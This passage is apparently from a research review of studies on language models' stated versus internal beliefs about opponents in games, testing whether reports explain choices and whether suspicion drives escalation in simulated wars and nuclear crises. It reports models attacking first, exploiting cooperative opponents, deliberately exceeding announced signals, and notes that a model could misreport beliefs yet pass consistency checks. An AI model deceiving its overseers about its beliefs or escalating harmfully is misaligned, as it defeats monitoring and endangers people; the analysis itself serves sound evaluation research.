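In early rounds, internal readings followed Bayes' rule more closely than stated beliefs did, and for Llama in the repeated games their slope was close to 1. The coefficient for internal readings then fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope also fell below 1, meaning its internal readings changed too little in response to later moves. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became less coherent, but more slowly.

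Some of this decline could come from measuring changes in log-odds, where tiny differences in probability become large near certainty. A move from 0.98 to 0.99 is about as large as one from 0.50 to 0.67, so a slight imprecision late in a game can hide a correct update. Plotting the changes separately for games in which the belief is still near 0.50 would show how much of the decline remains.

If the decline is real, the same attack or act of restraint could shift a model's suspicion less in round 12 than in round 2. A model that became suspicious early would then be slow to recover. There is a hint of this in Llama's activations, where after fifteen rounds a probe could recover the opponent's first and latest actions much more easily than those in the middle.

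### Why the two findings do not conflict

Wu and Shi found that a model's ratings of malice roughly matched its internal readings. Sobotka and colleagues found internal readings more accurate than stated answers. Both findings could hold for the same model, as these invented figures for four opponents illustrate.

| Opponent | Internal reading | Stated probability of an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressor | 0.8 | 0.6 |
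| Aggressor | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Security-seeker | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Security-seeker | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both columns average 0.5, so comparing their averages shows no difference. With a cutoff of 0.5, however, the internal readings identify all four opponents and the stated probabilities only two. Wu and Shi compared average levels of an attributed motive that had no correct answer, whereas Sobotka and colleagues measured accuracy about facts the experimenter knew, such as an opponent's card or strategy.

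Wu and Shi trained their probes on cases with clear motives, so the probes can show whether a model leans towards or away from attributing malice. The probes in the game study learned to predict the truth, so they may not show such a leaning.

A study of attributed hostility could use a probe trained on clear cases in a game with programmed opponents. The researcher would take the probe's reading after one attack, before asking the model any question, and compare it with both the model's stated probability and the Bayesian benchmark of 0.63. If the reading corresponded to about 0.85 and the model's stated probability was then 0.63, the stated answer would be correct. But a researcher who relied on it alone would miss excess suspicion that might still affect the model's next move.

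## Whether stated beliefs account for an agent's choices

An agent's next move may not fit its report if a suspicion it left out still affects that move. Economists check this fit in people by counting how often a player's move is the best response to the player's own stated forecast. People fall well short of 100 per cent, so their rates are a useful benchmark for software.

### How often people act on their own forecasts

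Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play a game with two actions, Green and Red, sixty times against the same opponent. Before each choice, each student wrote down how likely the opponent was to play each action and was paid for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule. If *p* is the probability that the opponent plays Green, a player in the first role earns 3 + 3*p* on average from Green and 5 − 2*p* from Red, so Green is the best response when *p* is above 0.4.

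The students chose the best response to their own forecast in about 75 per cent of rounds, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. Nyarko and Schotter also worked out what the students would have chosen if they had expected the opponent to repeat its last move, or to keep to its average past behaviour. Each of these assumptions matched only about 55 per cent of choices. The stated forecasts explained the students' choices much better, even though using the opponent's past average as the forecast would have earned slightly more under the scoring rule ($4.43, against $4.26 for the students' forecasts).

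Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found much less consistency. Their participants played 14 games once each, with three actions per player, and failed to choose the best response to their own forecasts in almost half of them. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, used ten games of the same size, also played once each, and found that 67.2 per cent of choices were best responses to participants' stated beliefs.

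*Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (Rey-Biel, 2005), an earlier version of that work, suggests three reasons for the difference. The players' payoffs always added up to the same total, so concern for the joint total could not affect their choices. Rey-Biel asked how many of ten opponents would choose each action, which may be easier to answer than a question about probabilities. He used single-digit payoffs, which make the best response easier to calculate. The constant total probably explains little, because Rey-Biel's published rates were 69 per cent in games with a constant total and 65 per cent in the others, as listed in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024).

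Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker offer a more troubling explanation, that people see a game differently when they choose an action than when they state a belief. The working-paper version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* reports that players seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs.

Wolff and Folli tested whether uncertainty was responsible. In each of 24 tasks, their 55 participants chose one of four boxes and won €7 if a participant in an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. The best response is the box that the other person is least likely to have picked. Participants chose it about 68 per cent of the time, and seeing more of the earlier choices did not raise the rate. Wolff and Folli propose that people draw a new probability from a range each time they need one, rather than holding a fixed one. When they asked another group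 to state the same belief twice, seven seconds apart, people often gave different answers.

Suppose a player in the stag hunt defects when its forecast that the other player will defect is above two-thirds. Each forecast it draws is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and it reports one draw but acts on a second, independent one. In two-ninths of cases it reports a forecast below the threshold but defects, and in another two-ninths it reports one above the threshold but cooperates. The player therefore contradicts its own report 44 per cent of the time, although it hides nothing and always chooses the best response to the forecast it acts on.

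Random choice succeeds less often when there are more actions, so the raw rates are not directly comparable. The last column below rescales people's rates so that random choice is 0% and perfect consistency is 100%.

| Study | Actions per player | Best responses | Random choice | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 54% | 33% | 31% |
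| Rey-Biel (2009) | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |

The figure of 54 per cent comes from a comparison in *Online Appendix for Beliefs in Repeated Games*. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel observe there that rates tend to be lower when people play each game once or get no feedback. The size of the games explains part of that pattern, since Rey-Biel's participants covered as much of the distance in single games as Nyarko and Schotter's did over sixty rounds. Better evidence that experience raises consistency comes from a 2012 study by Hyndman and colleagues, included in the same comparison. Between the first and second ten rounds, consistency rose from 60 to 73 per cent in three-action games and from 49 to 63 per cent in four-action games.

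### Testing a report without knowing what the agent wants

A best-response rate is meaningful only if the experimenter knows what the player values. A player that reports a 0.3 chance of defection and then defects seems inconsistent in the ordinary stag hunt, but the same choice is correct if the player loses 10 points when it alone cooperates. With a language model, the experimenter cannot assume even that it prefers more money.

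Yamin and colleagues ask whether any reasonable agent that held the reported belief could have made the same choices, whatever it wanted. They define a reasonable agent as one that tends to choose actions with higher expected value, though it may also choose partly at random or out of habit. The only restriction on what the agent wants is that the value of an action must depend only on the action and the true state of the world. Without this restriction, an experimenter could explain any behaviour by supposing, for example, that the agent likes attacking after certain prompts.

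They derive two conditions. The first is that the report must contain everything the agent knows about the truth that affects its choice. Let *θ* be the true state, *a* the action and *p* the reported probability. Then

Pr(*θ* | *a*, *p*) = Pr(*θ* | *p*).

Once an observer knows the agent's stated belief, learning the agent's action should not help the observer guess the truth. Statisticians call a stated belief with this property a sufficient statistic, so this can be called the sufficiency test.

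In a hypothetical test, an agent can arm or hold back against opponents whose type the computer has fixed. In 700 rounds, the agent reports a 30 per cent probability that the opponent is an aggressor.

| Agent's action | Rounds | Opponent is an aggressor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Holds back | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| All rounds | 700 | 210 | 30% |

The report is perfectly calibrated, because 30 per cent of these opponents are aggressors. Yet the agent arms much more often against aggressors than against the others, so some evidence of the opponent's type in the record of play affects its action but not its report. Predicting the type from the report alone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Using the action as well reduces the error by 14 per cent, to 0.18.

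Concealment is only one possible cause. If the agent rounds its reports to the nearest ten, a report of 30 per cent covers beliefs from 25 to 35 per cent, and its actions could reflect differences within that range. Rounding well-calibrated beliefs could not produce shares as far apart as 15 and 50 per cent, but random variation in the reports could, because the action is then a second reading of the same underlying belief. The experimenter can reduce this problem by asking for the belief several times in separate conversations and averaging the answers.

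### Why the opponent's type must come first

The test gives misleading results if the agent's action can change the "truth" against which its reports are checked. Suppose the experimenter checks the reports against whether the opponent attacks in the next round. Every opponent is frightened, and attacks with probability 0.50 if the agent has just armed and 0.15 if the agent has held back. The agent knows this, arms at random in three rounds out of seven, and honestly reports a 30 per cent chance of an attack before it chooses.

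The results would be identical to those in the table, with attacks following 50 per cent of the rounds in which the agent armed and 15 per cent of the others. But this agent's arming caused the extra attacks, and the agent has withheld nothing.

Having the computer fix the opponent's type before the game avoids this problem, because the agent's moves cannot change it. The agent's earlier moves may have influenced the record of play, but the experimenter shows the agent the same record when asking for its belief and for its action. The agent's answer could also validly be checked against the opponent's move in the same simultaneous round, but this would test how well the agent predicts a move rather than what it believes about the opponent's type.

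### Whether choices change with the report

Yamin and colleagues' other condition is that the agent's choices shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. Let *q*ₐ(*p*) be the probability that the agent chooses action *a* when it reports *p*. Let *d*ₐ be the value of that action when the condition is present minus its value when the condition is absent. For any two reports *p* < *p*′, the requirement is

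Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′) *d*ₐ,

where the sums run over all the actions. As the report rises, the agent should move towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the condition is present. This is a monotonicity test. The experimenter does not know the values *d*ₐ, so a program searches for any set of values, scaled from 0 to 1, that makes the sum rise throughout.

Suppose an agent has only two actions, and the experimenter sorts its reports into five groups, from lowest to highest. The agent arms in 5, 20, 40, 70 and 85 per cent of the rounds in these groups, respectively. The smallest increase from one group to the next is 15 percentage points, so the agent passes with a margin of 0.15. If the second and third figures were swapped, arming would fall by 20 points between those groups and the margin would be −0.20.

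An agent that armed less often as its reported suspicion rose could also pass the test. The program's results would imply that this agent values arming more against security-seekers, perhaps because they are easier to exploit. The test requires a steady relationship between reported suspicion and arming, but the researcher has to judge whether its direction makes sense.

### Results from medical diagnosis

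Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to four sets of medical cases. Two sets came from real records of structural heart disease and diabetes, and two from an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. They sampled 200 cases from each set and repeated the questions five times.

In one conversation, a model read a case and gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it read the same case and either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. Using separate conversations avoids a problem in experiments with people, where asking players for their beliefs can change how they play. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) reports such a change only in players whose possible payoffs were very unequal.

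All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how much the action added, the researchers trained one program to predict the true diagnosis from the reported probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the model's action. The table gives the average reduction in squared error from adding the action, followed by the results of the monotonicity test.

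| Model | Error reduction from adding the action (95% interval) | Average monotonicity margin | Tasks with a clearly positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.052 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.063 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.112 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.074 | 2 of 4 |

Llama's reports omitted about as much as those of the agent in the arming example. The other models' reports covered most of the relevant information on average, but coverage varied widely between tasks. Adding DeepSeek's action reduced the error by 22 per cent for heart disease but increased it slightly for crying, even though the crying data had clearly failed the sufficiency test. Data can therefore clearly fail the test even when adding the action does little to improve prediction.

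Only Llama on the fever cases clearly failed the monotonicity test, with a margin of −0.011. The remaining six combinations were consistent with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the reports rose but never moved in the wrong direction.

An agent's stated probabilities can guide its choices even if they break the rules of probability. In the first section's example, the probability of an aggressor before play should equal the weighted average of its probability after an attack and after a peaceful round, with weights equal to the chance of each outcome: 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30. Yamin and colleagues ran the same check on models, using medical facts that they could reveal or withhold. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a program trained on the true frequencies, and models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this check.

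A simpler test compares a model's stated belief with a bet. According to Yamin and colleagues, *Incoherent beliefs & inconsistent actions in large language models* (Pal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models bet on events in the direction of their beliefs. Suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the opponent is an aggressor. A model that reports a 30 per cent probability of this and buys the ticket should expect to lose 20 cents, so its bet contradicts its report if it wants money. Such contradictions are easy to recognise, but a bet in the right direction is weak evidence for the exact figure, since any report below 50 per cent would justify refusing the ticket.

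### Scoring every decision in a game

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, compared language models' stated beliefs with their actions in competitive games. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played two kinds of poker, a dice-bluffing game and two other games with hidden information against four programmed opponents, making about 1.2 million decisions in the main runs. After each decision, the researchers gave the model a separate prompt that described the same situation without the chosen action, and asked how probable each possibility was for the opponent's hidden card, die or other private information.

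The researchers compared these probabilities with the equilibrium posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. They measured the difference as total variation distance, the amount of probability the model would have to move between possibilities to match that posterior. For example, a report of 0.85 where the posterior is 0.63 has a distance of 0.22. The three models' average distances were between 0.250 and 0.288. That is closer than spreading the probability evenly over all possibilities (about 0.34), but further off than keeping the starting probabilities and ignoring everything the opponent did (0.17 to 0.23).

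This comparison is somewhat harsh, because only one of the four opponents was programmed to play the equilibrium strategy. Another opponent bet whenever it could, so its bets carried no information about its cards. A model that noticed this and ignored the bets would have moved away from the reference.

Kingston and colleagues then checked whether each action was a best response to the belief the model had stated, whether or not that belief was correct. The models put 39 to 53 per cent of their probability on best responses, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for random play. In the simplest poker game, OLMo's choice never depended on its card once its seat and available moves were fixed, so any match with a best response was a coincidence. The researchers therefore also analysed separately the pairings of game and opponent in which the model's action depended on the situation in more than half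 of its decisions.

| Model | Distance covered from random choice to full consistency | Agreement above chance where actions responded to the situation | Pairings in that comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24% | 0.19 | 12 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 9% | 0.17 | 4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 5% | −0.04 | 4 |

Qwen and Mistral acted on their stated beliefs to some extent, while OLMo did slightly worse than chance. All three followed their stated beliefs less closely than the people in the earlier experiments did, though a best response is harder to find in poker because it depends on later moves. The models are small and do not reason at length before answering, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

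Differences between the two prompts may have caused part of the mismatch. The belief prompt told the model to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the action prompt did not describe the opponent. A model could have reported a belief about a perfect player and then chosen an action against an ordinary one. An experimenter studying suspicion should describe the opponent the same way in both prompts. The hidden facts in this study were cards and dice, so it did not measure attributed hostility or beliefs about an opponent's type.

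### Agreement without a causal belief

An agent can pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests without using the belief it reports. For example, a program could count the opponent's attacks and, when asked for its belief, look up the count in a table and report 0.30 for no attacks, 0.63 for one and 0.87 for two. It arms if the count is two. The program passes because its report already identifies the count, so its action adds no further information about the opponent, and because it arms more often as the report rises. Deleting the table would not change any of its moves.

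Agents that always take the same action pass the sufficiency test even more easily. An always-defect program attacks aggressors and security-seekers alike, so its action gives no information about the opponent's type, whatever belief it reports. It also cannot clearly fail the monotonicity test, because its choices never change. Kingston and colleagues therefore had good reason to separate cases where a model's action did not respond to the situation.

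The tests also fail to detect an agent that consistently understates its beliefs. If an agent always reports half the probability it believes, an observer can recover the belief by doubling the report, so the action still adds no information beyond the report. The choices also keep the same order, because a higher belief always produces a higher report. An agent could believe that its opponent is an aggressor with probability 0.80, report 0.40, arm based on the 0.80 and still pass. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing is closer to failing to disprove a report than to proving it, and that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

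When the same person states a belief and makes a choice, the choice may influence the stated belief. Nyarko and Schotter consider whether players chose an action by some unknown rule and then stated a belief to justify it. They could rule out that players were actually responding to the opponent's average past actions, because many choices fitted the stated forecast but not that average. Other rules remain possible, and the same doubt applies to a language model that gives its assessment and its move in one answer.

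A third factor may also produce both the belief and the choice. Aoyagi and colleagues review experiments in which people contribute to a common fund and give more when they expect others to give more. They cite Smith, who points out that these expectations are not independent of the person's own behaviour, so attributing the whole correlation to belief overstates the effect of belief. Generous people may give more and assume that others are generous too. Similarly, an aggressive agent could attack often and expect attacks from everyone, with neither tendency causing the other. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the belief while keeping the payoffs and the record of play the same, and see whether the agent's move changed.

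## Suspicion and escalation in recorded games

If suspicion leads to escalation, an agent that comes to see its counterpart as hostile should then act more harmfully than before. Several researchers have recorded language models' judgments and moves in conflict games, which makes it possible to check for this pattern. Finding it would not prove that the suspicion caused the attack. An alarming prompt could produce both, the model could attack for gain, or it could choose an attack and then describe its counterpart as hostile to justify it.

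In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model play rival nations over 14 simulated days. Each copy wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning before choosing its actions, and some justified violence as deterrence or as a first strike. The copies were not asked for a forecast or a separate judgment of motive.

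### Attacking before there is any evidence

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, two copies of a model chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes in the same order as a prisoner's dilemma. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the basic prompt described the number of periods only as unknown.

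Chupilkin tested three variations of the game, one with a third agent, one with an announced length of exactly ten periods, and one in which the agents could send public messages. Each of four models played the original game and each variation 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an attack, which Chupilkin calls war.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Ten periods announced | Messages |
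|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Of the 52 wars in the basic game, 51 began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other act. Any suspicion behind those attacks must have come from the model's training or the prompt, so these wars don't show how models interpret an opponent's behaviour. In 25 of the 52 wars, only one agent attacked, although both were copies of the same model playing under the same rules. Random variation in the models' answers was evidently enough to change whether an agent attacked.

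The attackers also didn't need to suspect the other player, because attacking is the better choice in any single round of a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other player does. If the payoffs had been ranked as in a stag hunt, the only motive to attack would have been fear that the other player would.

Announcing the number of periods led to war in all 80 games, including all 20 of Sonnet's. The announcement contained no information about the other agent's motives, but it gave each agent a reason to expect an attack. In the tenth and last period, neither agent could lose future cooperation by attacking, and the same logic then applies to the ninth period and so on back to the first. Gemini and GPT-5 wrote out this argument. Sonnet's war rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent after a change that could make an agent more likely to expect an attack without making it attribute more hostility to the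 other agent.

Adding a third agent increases the risk of war even if no agent becomes more suspicious, because a single attacker can start a war. If each GPT-5 Mini agent independently attacks in half of its games, war breaks out in 75 per cent of two-agent games, which matches the recorded rate, and in 87.5 per cent of three-agent games. By the same calculation, a third agent would raise the overall rate across all four models from 65 to about 71 per cent. The remaining ten points or so of the recorded increase reflect a change in the agents' behaviour, mostly Sonnet's.

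When agents could send messages, the number of first-period wars fell from 51 out of 80 in the basic game to 33 out of 80. As Chupilkin describes the game, agents could read each other's messages only in later periods, so this fall must have come from the prospect of communicating or from the different prompt. Messages may have helped to keep the peace later, but this is hard to judge because only one war in the basic game began after the first period.

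### What the written reasons measured

The agents explained their own moves but gave no forecasts and did not rate each other's motives. Chupilkin sorted these explanations by looking for recurring phrases. He put each one in one of four categories according to its main argument, or in a fifth if it was unclear. The table gives the percentages he reports for each version.

| Main argument | Basic game | Three agents | Ten periods announced | Messages |
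|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution or striking first | 27.9 | 34.4 | – | – |
| Cooperating because the end is unknown | 50.8 | 41.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning back from the last period | 1.2 | 1.8 | 27.3 | – |
| Trust or signalling | 5.1 | – | – | 14.0 |

These are percentages of entries, and peaceful games produced far more entries than wars did. A game that ended in the first period produced two entries, while a peaceful game of ten periods produced twenty. If every agent wrote one entry per period, the basic game produced 666 entries, 400 of them from Sonnet, which never attacked in that game. About 186 entries were precautionary, but agents attacked only 79 times, so at least 107 precautionary entries must have accompanied a decision to do nothing. The rise in precaution with three agents may also partly reflect which models' games lasted longest.

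The precautionary category also includes both suspicion and general caution. In one entry, GPT-5 called attacking the "maximin, risk-dominant choice" because it avoided the worst payoff, an argument that requires no belief about the other agent. In another, GPT-5 wrote that attacking would bring the best result against peaceful agents and avoid the worst result against hostile ones. A coding scheme that allows only one main argument per entry has to drop one of these reasons.

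The models may also have fitted their explanations to their moves. Chupilkin's prompt listed the action first, then the message, then the reasoning, so a model that followed this order had already written its move when it began to explain it. Some models may have reasoned privately before answering, but the log would not show it. Rivera and colleagues put the reasoning first, which is better for this purpose, though a model can still write reasons for a choice it is already inclined to make.

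### An opponent that only retaliates

Longer games give a model more evidence about its opponent, and sometimes the model's own moves produce that evidence. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran with a DeepSeek model, every run of mutual defection against tit-for-tat began with a defection by the model. As those runs grew longer, the model defected more and more often mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect. The table compares the first ten rounds with the last ten, using the probabilities the model gave after it finished reasoning.

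| Opponent | Belief in the correct strategy, early | Belief in the correct strategy, late | Probability of defecting, early | Probability of defecting, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Always cooperate | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

More defection is not in itself a sign of more suspicion. The model defected most against the opponent that always cooperated, once it was certain that this opponent would never retaliate. This was exploitation, and it was the best response. The row for tit-for-tat, taken alone, fits a spiral in which suspicion increases defection, but defection rose at least as much against the other two opponents. It also rose against grim, from 0.63 to 0.93. A general drift towards defecting could therefore explain some of the change against tit-for-tat.

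The effect of reasoning also suggests that misidentification alone did not cause the defections. Against tit-for-tat, the model assigned a probability of 0.71 to cooperating before it reasoned and 0.35 afterwards, but its accuracy in identifying tit-for-tat hardly changed. If misidentification were the only cause, accuracy should have fallen too. Reasoning may have made the model more confident in its wrong answers, or made defection more attractive for some other reason, such as the payoffs of a single round.

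Tirapongprasert and colleagues also split the rounds by whether the model gave the correct strategy a probability of at least one-half. Against tit-for-tat, rounds with a correct belief tended to end in cooperation. However, the record of play may explain both the belief and the cooperation. A record full of mutual defections makes tit-for-tat harder to recognise, and it may also lead the model to keep defecting. To isolate the effect of the belief, a researcher would have to compare rounds in which the model saw the same record but reached different conclusions about its opponent.

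### When defecting is a mistake even under uncertainty

When the ten rounds visible to the model contained only mutual defection, it was reasonable for the model to assign equal probability to tit-for-tat, always-defect and an already provoked grim strategy. Its failure to identify its opponent was therefore excusable, but this uncertainty does not make constant defection the best response.

The prompt gave the game a 70 per cent chance of continuing after each round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that keeps defecting can expect 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.33 further points against any of the three opponents. The player could instead cooperate once, then defect while it waits for the reply. If the opponent cooperates in that second round, it has copied the player's first move and must be tit-for-tat, so the player cooperates from then on. Otherwise the player keeps defecting.

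| Plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect or provoked grim | Average at one-third each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep defecting | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Cooperate once as a test | 6.93 | 2.33 | 3.87 |

An agent loses one point if the test fails and gains 3.6 if it succeeds, so the test is worth trying whenever the probability that the other player is using tit-for-tat exceeds about 22 per cent. If an agent reports well-founded uncertainty but never makes the test, its moves alone don't show whether it is cautious, looks only one round ahead, or is acting on more suspicion than it reports.

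### Whether the belief comes first

Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied the direction of influence by looking at the order of events within each round's reasoning. After every sentence, they recorded how probable the model thought each opponent was and how likely it was to defect. They then ran a Granger test, a standard way to see which of two series tends to move first. It tested whether changes in one probability helped predict later changes in the other, beyond what the other's own earlier changes predicted.

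Changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than changes in action predicted later changes in belief, for every opponent and at every delay tested. The gap between the two standardised coefficients was 0.168 for always-cooperate, 0.126 for always-defect, 0.084 for tit-for-tat, 0.049 for the random opponent and 0.032 for grim. The gap was smaller against the opponents that the model had trouble recognising, where a mistaken belief could do the most harm.

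The model's beliefs about its opponent also settled before its choice of action. The belief reached its final value after a median of 29 per cent of the reasoning against always-defect and 88 per cent against tit-for-tat, while the choice of action settled after about 98 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that the model chose its move at the outset and then wrote a view of the opponent to justify it.

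But the usual order of the model's reasoning would produce a similar pattern. In most of its reasoning, the model reviewed the history, then identified the opponent, then calculated payoffs, so the belief would come before the choice even if the payoffs alone determined the choice. A sentence about a past defection could also change the belief immediately and the choice a little later, without the belief influencing the choice. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the model's internal representations as guiding its decisions, not as their only cause, and leave experiments that alter those representations to future work.

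The analysis also covers only a single round's reasoning. Over a whole game, the model's defections also influenced its later reasoning. They caused tit-for-tat to defect, and the model treated those defections as evidence that its opponent was always-defect.

### Exploitation and punishment in the activations

The Jacobian lens translates a model's activations into words, and its readings do not depend on what the model writes. In the round where the model's reasoning led it to suspect that tit-for-tat was exploiting it, forms of "exploit" appeared among the lens's top words 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote one. The model ended the round by defecting.

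That sequence fits a model that became suspicious before it said so. The results for all 250 games are harder to read as suspicion. Tirapongprasert and colleagues divided the reasoning for each round into 40 parts and counted the parts in which the lens's twenty highest-scoring candidates included words from a given family. Words for exploitation appeared in 25.4 per cent of the parts against the random opponent and 22.7 per cent against always-cooperate, but in only 13.9 per cent against always-defect. If these words expressed a fear of being exploited, they should have been most common against always-defect. The pattern fits a model considering whether to exploit its opponent.

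Words for punishment varied more sensibly with the opponent. They appeared in 70.4 per cent of the parts against tit-for-tat and 68.4 per cent against grim, the two opponents that retaliate. But they also appeared in 59.4 per cent against always-cooperate, which never punishes, and most often (74.2 per cent) against the random opponent. The words were so common even without retaliation that a single appearance means little.

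Punishment words appeared in the lens but never in the written text in 70.6 per cent of rounds. For the group "selfish", "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive", the figure was 96.9 per cent. A word counts as present if it enters the top twenty even once in a long passage, so many of these rounds may contain only a passing association. "Sucker" is also the standard name for the lone cooperator's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma. Lens readings can reveal topics that the written reasoning leaves out, but they do not establish that the model was hiding a belief about its opponent's motives.

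### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

Of these studies, Payne's comes closest to recording suspicion in full, because the models assessed the opponent and forecast its next action before choosing their own. They chose from 30 written options, which Payne scored from −95 (surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), with all-out conventional war at 100 and a limited nuclear strike at 450. The models did not see the scores.

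The table gives each model's forecasting errors over all its games and the average level of its own actions. A positive bias means opponents acted more aggressively than the model forecast.

| Model | Average error | Bias | Average miss when the forecast was too low | Own actions, no deadline | Own actions, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 172 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 179 | 183 | 180 |
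| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 135 | 78 | 200 |

The scale makes these errors hard to interpret. A difference of 40 points separates broad economic sanctions (30) from a ground offensive (70), but it is smaller than the gap between neighboring nuclear options. The average errors therefore depend mostly on turns in which someone threatened or used nuclear weapons. They also measure the accuracy of action forecasts rather than attributed hostility.

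Payne suggests that Gemini's tendency to overpredict aggression may explain its aggressive responses. Claude's results count against this, because its forecasts had almost no bias, yet its actions were about as aggressive as Gemini's. GPT-5.2's results fit the suggestion better, because it underpredicted aggression and was the most restrained model in games without a deadline. Three models are too few for either comparison to establish much.

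A better test would compare turns within the same game to see whether a model escalated further after forecasting a more aggressive move. Payne recorded the necessary data over 329 turns but does not report such a test. The result would need careful interpretation because the simulation links forecasts to actions. Each model saw its forecast again when it chose its action and had to explain the choice in relation to that forecast. The side that took the more extreme action also usually gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions. A model that expected a severe attack therefore had a reason to choose a severe action even if it thought its opponent was merely frightened.

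Models also escalated because they expected no attack. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted accordingly, and its opponents learned that they could press it safely. Claude beat it in all three of these games. In one, Claude pointed to GPT-5.2's retreat from a nuclear threat and concluded that its leaders "lack true resolve". Escalation can therefore follow a low forecast of aggression, as it did here, or a high one, when a model attacks out of fear. If both kinds of escalation are common, an analysis that pools all turns could find almost no relationship between forecast and escalation, even though forecasts strongly affect both kinds.

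GPT-5.2 probably attributed too little hostility to Claude in a game that it lost decisively. It noticed that Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, but put this down to "poor self-calibration". Claude's private reasoning suggests that it often exceeded its signals on purpose.

Because the model gives its assessment and forecast in separate stages before choosing a move, it is harder for it to invent suspicion afterwards to justify that move. This could still happen over a whole game, because an assessment on turn 6 follows five turns of the model's own actions and may justify a course it is already on. The same assessment also did not always lead to the same move. Facing Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it chose to de-escalate. When it played another copy of itself, it recognised an escalatory spiral and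 then launched an expanded nuclear campaign, explaining that backing down would look weak to rivals worldwide.

### When the prompt supplies the suspicion

Some of the suspicion in the models' assessments came from Payne's prompts. The briefing for one of the two states described the rival leader as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. GPT-5.2 wrote of Gemini that its "leadership profile suggests erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". Payne presents this characterisation as having emerged organically, but the model may only have been repeating its briefing.

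Some scenarios told each player that the other was planning to destroy it. Those scenarios also had deadlines, so it is hard to know what made GPT-5.2 shift from restraint to aggression.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the prompt alleged about the rival | GPT-5.2's highest action in each game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Testing the player's resolve | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | Contesting or defending global leadership | 175–450 |
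| Resource race | 15 turns | Competing for the same minerals | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | Growing stronger with every day of delay | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Working to overthrow the government | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | Preparing a nuclear attack | 950–1,000 |

(Accidents produced both of the 1,000s.)

GPT-5.2 also escalated sharply in the resource race and the standoff, although those prompts alleged no plan to destroy it. In one resource race, it was behind on the last turn and would lose everything if nothing changed. It ordered a limited nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won. That explanation concerns the rules and the score, and would have made equal sense whether the rival was greedy or frightened. GPT-5.2 played only two games in each of the four deadline scenarios, and the stakes differed as well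 as the deadlines, so we cannot tell from the table how much each contributed to the change.

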